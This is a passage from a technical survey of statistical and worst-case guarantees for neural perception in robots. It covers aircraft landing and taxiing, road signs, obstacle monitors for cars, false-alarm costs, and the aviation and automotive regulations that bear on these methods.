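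$$1 - (1-\lambda)^N,$$

provided that it starts safely and never runs out of permitted actions. With λ = 0.0005 and 100 steps, this is 4.9%.

With imperfect perception, the shield is designed to give a weaker guarantee about a single step. The chosen action should very probably leave a safe way to continue, assuming that perception is perfect from then on. In the taxiing case study, the shield could lower the probability of reaching an unsafe state compared with a shield that trusts a single estimate. The calculation of that probability uses a model of perception errors built from measured error rates, so the result depends on those rates staying the same.

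### Exchangeable data or a worst case

Keeping the error rates the same is difficult in a closed loop, because the robot's actions determine what it sees next. A small perception error may steer an aircraft slightly off the centre line, where the calibration set has few images and perception is worse, which leads to a larger error. The frames from that drive are not exchangeable with the calibration images, even if the weather, camera and taxiway have not changed. A new controller or shield also changes which states the robot visits, so images collected with the old one may no longer be suitable for calibration. Calibrating on whole drives with the final controller avoids these problems, as long as the conditions stay the same.

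A worst-case proof makes no assumption about how often each image occurs. It holds even if an attacker always chooses the worst image in the perturbation set, whereas a conformal bound calibrated on ordinary images does not protect against such an attacker. But someone has to define a set that contains every image the robot will receive, which is hard for rain and glare. Conformal prediction needs only a sample of those conditions. If a robot calibrated in dry weather drives into rain, its error bound is no longer guaranteed, and the calculation does not detect this.

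The two kinds of bound can be combined, as in the car-following example. The global bound of 0.0568 covers any disturbance of up to 2/255 per pixel, including a deliberate one. A conformal bound could replace the unproven figure of 0.0730 for undisturbed images. If the largest error in 1,999 suitable calibration images were below 0.0832, the total error would stay under the limit of 0.14 through 100 control steps with a probability of at least 95%. This would still assume that the images, before any disturbance, resemble the calibration data.

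## Which robotic applications could use these guarantees?

A guarantee about perception is useful if it covers the disturbances that cause harm and is available while the robot can still react. The table compares five applications by the harm to prevent, the disturbance to cover, the time allowed and the strongest evidence so far.

| Application | Harm to prevent | Disturbance to cover | Time allowed | Strongest evidence so far |
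| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft landing | A wrong position close to the ground | Camera pose, weather, light, unfamiliar runways | Tens of milliseconds per frame | Statistical margins around the runway box, and a consistency check on its corners |
| Aircraft taxiing | Leaving the taxiway | Sideways position, heading, look of the surface | One control step, but the aircraft can stop | Proofs on images from a learned generator |
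| Road signs | A missed or misread sign | Viewpoint, stickers, dirt | A few seconds | Proofs for 11 competition queries in which only two inputs vary, none for camera motion on the networks tested |
| Road obstacles | A collision | Viewpoint, weather, missing lidar returns | Fractions of a second | Smoothed camera–lidar detectors and a small monitor, both in simulation |
| Indoor robots | Hitting a person or a shelf | Camera motion, moving objects, lighting | Often under a second | Smoothing over camera poses in a simulated room |

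Engineers can use a guarantee before deployment as part of the evidence for approving the robot. They can also run a check on every frame and, when it fails, switch to a fallback such as a stop or a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away). Another design leaves the complex perception system unverified and uses a small verified program to check its conclusions.

### Landing: keeping the whole runway in the crop

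In the landing design described at the start, the software crops the image to the box around the runway before looking for the corners. A box can overlap the runway well and still cut off a corner. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, the pose becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners.

The study uses LARD, the predecessor of the LARD 2.0 dataset, with 11,546 synthetic images for training, 2,886 for validation and 2,315 for testing. Only the test set contains real photographs. Two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, had an average precision of 96.9% and 98.1% on the test set. Average precision falls with every wrong box and every missed runway. When a box also had to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. This drop is less serious than it sounds, because a good detector puts each edge slightly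 inside the true one about as often as slightly outside, so all four edges are rarely outside at once.

Conformal prediction can correct this by enlarging the boxes. On calibration images with known runways, the software measures how far each true edge lies outside the predicted one. The study allowed a failure rate of 30% and split it equally among the four sides, so each edge moves outwards far enough to cover the true edge in about 92.5% of the calibration boxes. By the union bound, a new box then contains the whole runway with probability at least 70%. The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fixed share of the box's width and height.

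| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side | Average precision, usual criterion | Average precision, whole runway required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7% | 52.7% |

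The share of boxes that contain the runway exceeds the 70% target because the union bound allows for the case where no two edges fail on the same image. If the four edges failed independently, the share would be 0.925⁴, or 73%, which is close to the measured values.

The last column makes the method look weaker than it is. With one runway per image, a box that cuts off a corner counts both as a wrong box and as a missed runway, so the score is roughly the square of the share in the second column. For example, a share of 77% gives a score of about 59%, close to the reported 56.9%.

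Fixed margins work poorly for distant runways, whose boxes are small. For YOLOv5, they add about 21 pixels to the width of every box, so a box 20 pixels wide roughly doubles in width. The enlarged box may fail the usual overlap criterion, which probably explains why fixed margins reduce average precision more in the fourth column.

A failure rate of 30% is fine for comparing methods but far too high for a landing. With the risk split among four sides, guaranteeing a failure rate of α requires at least 4/α − 1 calibration images, so even the full set of 2,315 test images could not guarantee a rate below 0.17% per image. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second takes about 82 seconds to cross the operational design domain that Bougacha and colleagues define. At 10 frames per second, a failure rate of 0.17% over those 820 frames still allows 1.4 bad crops per approach on average.

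This guarantee is statistical, not worst-case, so it does not cover a particular image that an attacker or unusual snowfall has altered.

### Landing: checking that the corners fit together

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, work on the next stage. Their network produces a heat map for each of the four runway corners and takes a weighted average of the grid positions, which can locate a corner more finely than one pixel. It also predicts a standard deviation σ for every coordinate. Training minimises a loss which, for a coordinate with error e, has the standard form

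$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma.$$

A small σ makes the first term large if the prediction is wrong, while a large σ increases the second term regardless of the error. For a given error e, the loss is lowest at σ = |e|, so the network learns to predict the typical size of its errors.

The run-time check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal:

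1. Find the aircraft pose that best fits the predicted corners, giving less weight to coordinates with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the real corners would appear in the image from that pose.
3. Measure the mismatch with the predicted corners, divide each difference by its σ, and add up the squares.
4. Reject the frame if the total S exceeds a threshold t.

Four corners have eight coordinates, and a pose has six numbers. The fit uses up six of the eight, so two are left to reveal an error. If the prediction errors really are Gaussian with the predicted σ, S follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the false-alarm probability is

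$$P(S > t) = e^{-t/2}.$$

A threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm in 100 frames, and 27.6 gives one in a million.

They trained on 10,093 LARD images and validated on 1,261. The average corner error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the underlying network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a standard output layer. All versions ran at 30 to 60 frames per second on a consumer laptop. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When they imposed the same error on every validation image, the totals were clearly separated from those of normal predictions.

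That test covers a single, large error, so it doesn't show how small a fault the check would catch. The images were also cropped so that the whole runway was always in view, which assumes the first stage had already succeeded.

The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to σ. Valentin and colleagues note that raising every σ by about 20% would make the predictions fully calibrated on the validation set, so the network is slightly overconfident. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, S grows by a factor of 1.44, and a threshold meant to give one false alarm per million frames gives about 68. An 82-second approach at 30 frames per second has about 2,450 frames, so the expected rate rises from one false alarm in roughly 400 approaches to one in six. Increasing σ restores the intended rate but lets larger faults pass undetected.

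The check can also miss errors that move all four corners together. If they all shift sideways by 3 pixels, the picture is nearly the same as if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels had turned 0.17°. The solver then returns the wrong heading, but the corners still fit it, so S stays small. Valentin and colleagues say that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and can't detect perfectly correlated ones. Using more points, such as runway markings, would leave more coordinates for detecting faults, but a shift common to all of them would still look like a turn.

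This is therefore a monitor that can catch many inconsistent predictions, but nobody has proven that it catches every dangerous one. Worst-case certificates for landing networks cover much less. For example, Durand and colleagues certified 16% of test images for small camera shifts. They chose their runway-visibility classifier as a low-criticality example because the pilot still decides whether to land.

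### Taxiing

Taxiing is an easier problem because the aircraft moves slowly, two numbers describe its position relative to the centre line, and it can usually stop. The taxiing studies in the previous section also come closest to a guarantee about the vehicle's movement, but the worst-case proofs cover only images from a learned generator, and the shield's guarantee is statistical.

Stopping is also unsafe in some places. An aircraft that halts while crossing an active runway may be in more danger than one that keeps going with a poor position estimate. The fallback should therefore depend on the aircraft's location, which the software must determine without the perception module that has just failed.

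### Road signs

Durand and colleagues certified none of the traffic-sign images for camera motion, even though traffic signs are flat, which suits their method. The result was the same when they filled the area outside the original photograph with reflected image content instead of black, which might have confused the networks. They note that these networks already lacked robustness to small pixel changes, so networks trained for certification might do better.

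A car has more time to read a sign than to react to most obstacles. If it can read a sign from 50 metres away while travelling at 15 m/s, it has more than three seconds, or about 33 frames at 10 frames per second. The sign doesn't change during that time, so the car doesn't need a certificate for every frame. It could combine the frames with a map of known signs, although an out-of-date map would add errors. A sticker on the sign appears in every frame, so the 33 readings protect against it much less than independent readings would.

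### A small monitor for a complex car

A car can check its perception system's conclusions about obstacles instead of verifying the network. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues in the early 2020s, proposed a monitor that does this, an approach often called certified control. The paper cites a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, occasions when an automated driving system stopped being in control. Perception errors directly caused 21% of these and may have contributed to another 53%.

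Their "certificate" is different from a robustness certificate. It is a bundle of evidence about the current scene that the car's main software must submit with each proposed action. The software groups lidar points into objects, gives each object a velocity, and marks which groups are ground. The sensor can sign each point digitally, so the software can't invent any. The monitor then applies five tests:

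1. Neighbouring points on a path through each object are no more than a set distance apart.
2. The points' velocities are compatible with the object's velocity.
3. Every cell of a grid covering the space ahead contains at least one point.
4. Every point marked as ground is at ground level.
5. No point is closer than the distance the car needs to stop.

Suppose the main software overlooks a cyclist. If it leaves out the cyclist's points, some grid cells may be empty, which fails the third test. If it treats the points as road, they are too high. If it merges them with a parked car a few metres behind, the gap between the points is too large. If it submits the cyclist as a separate object, the fifth test compares the distance with the car's stopping distance. The argument only works if the grid cells are smaller than the cyclist. Otherwise, the software could fill a cell with a point that passed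 beside the bicycle.

The monitor is much simpler than the system it checks, so engineers have a realistic chance of verifying it. They don't need to bound the neural network, which can be any size. But the tests use only position and movement, so they can't check the color of a traffic light or the meaning of a sign.

Guajardo and colleagues tried the design on four scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. One resembled the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The main software separated the objects correctly, but the monitor found the bicycle too close for the car's speed and would have triggered emergency braking. They report no rates of missed hazards or false alarms, so the result shows that the idea can work but not how reliable it is.

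They also list several gaps. The monitor doesn't detect when the software splits one object into several. It doesn't account for sensor noise or missing points. And at some angles, consecutive laser points on a single object are so far apart that a correct scene fails the tests.

### Indoor, surgical and space robots

A slow indoor robot can usually stop safely, so it may not need as strong a guarantee as an aircraft. The best result is the 81.7% certified accuracy in MetaRoom, but it relies on a 3D map that would be hard to keep up to date in a warehouse where people and goods move all day. The flat-scene method isn't a good substitute among shelves and boxes.

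The evidence is thinner for surgery and space. Durand and colleagues mention that surgical systems use flat-surface geometry to align cameras with the workspace and to overlay anatomical models on camera views, but they did not certify a surgical network, and tissue that bends and moves would violate their assumptions. The space examples described earlier are a docking controller, which is not a camera network, and a frost classifier for stored images of Mars, whose mistakes wouldn't affect how a vehicle steers.

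### What a false alarm costs

A robot that switched to its fallback on every uncertified frame would be nearly useless at current certification rates. In MetaRoom, almost one frame in five would trigger a stop. An aircraft with Durand and colleagues' classifier would go around on about 84% of frames, even if the specification covered only camera shifts of 10 centimetres. The pilot would learn nothing from most of these alarms about whether the label was wrong.

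A monitor with a much lower false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous failures are rare. Suppose perception fails dangerously on one frame in 100,000. If a monitor catches 99% of these failures and raises a false alarm on one frame in 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real. Pilots and drivers may learn to ignore such a monitor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists over-trust and under-trust of AI outputs among the problems that make AI harder to approve.

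Requiring several failed checks in a row removes isolated false alarms. It works less well for an object at an awkward angle to the lidar, which can fail the same test for many frames. It also delays real alarms, which leaves the robot less distance to stop.

The fallback can also cause harm. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, and another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car travels 22.5 metres before it starts braking. Even if it then brakes equally hard, it hits the first car. The safety case therefore has to compare the accidents the monitor prevents with those it causes.

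A go-around is a routine manoeuvre, and the aircraft doesn't need to see the runway to climb away. But it uses fuel, adds traffic around the airport and may lead to a second approach in the same fog. If the monitor keeps rejecting frames, the crew needs another airport or another landing aid. The warning also has to come early enough. At the near end of Bougacha and colleagues' domain, 280 metres before the runway threshold, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second would reach the threshold in four seconds.

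### What aviation regulators ask for

European rules for AI in aviation were still proposals in September 2026. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for public comments. EASA wants to extend the framework later to parts of aviation that the AI Act doesn't single out. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking also list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected.

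EASA's concept papers give more detailed technical guidance. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3 for ten weeks of comments. EASA explains that it adds advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning. Certification projects don't have to wait for final rules, because EASA already applies the concept papers to individual projects through special conditions.

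In its September 2026 summary, EASA asks how an applicant has verified that a model performs, generalises and stays robust within its declared domain. The summary lists robustness testing among the evidence but doesn't mention formal proof. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an objective in EASA's concept papers under which applicants give quantifiable limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data. They can support these limits with tests and theoretical analysis, including robustness guarantees. Formal methods are still "being explored as acceptable means of compliance", and EASA has studied them in joint research with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer.

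A certificate could therefore count as evidence, but Bezzecchi and colleagues describe no requirement for one. Conformal prediction may fit the objective on new data more directly, since its guarantee concerns unseen images. Certificates fit better where applicants must show that small input changes have limited effects.

At first, the use of these guarantees in aviation will depend more on the intended application than on the method of proof. Aviation assigns software and hardware a design assurance level from A, for the most severe consequences, down to E. EASA will initially refuse machine learning in items at levels A and B. Landing guidance whose failure could cause a crash would normally fall into those levels, however good its robustness certificates are. A display that helps the pilot judge whether the runway is visible might qualify for a lower level.

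In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects and settles new questions case by case in documents called issue papers. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, favours starting with low-criticality functions and treats networks that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning in service.

Its characteristics for judging a trained model include sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. A Lipschitz constant or a certificate would provide direct evidence about sensitivity. The other characteristics, such as expected error and data completeness, need different evidence.

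### Industry standards and use in practice

A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, has been writing a standard called ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that its first release was planned for mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D. The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The draft describes a development process, from collecting data to installing the trained model on the aircraft. The FAA worries that the draft covers too much of the process and too little of the finished product. Certificates could help because they are evidence about the finished network, provided that engineers verify the version that runs on the aircraft.

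For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that can appear before a full international standard. A manufacturer can use it to structure a safety argument, but following it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

None of the robot studies above describes a vehicle in service that relies on a robustness certificate. The most advanced approval case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because it is only advisory and falls under level D. The FAA and the company agreed on how to show compliance and recorded this in an approved issue paper. Collins initially submitted evidence including the network's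 design and operating domain, its training data and process, and test results. The network doesn't perceive the outside world through a camera, so its approval offers little guidance on how to certify one that does.
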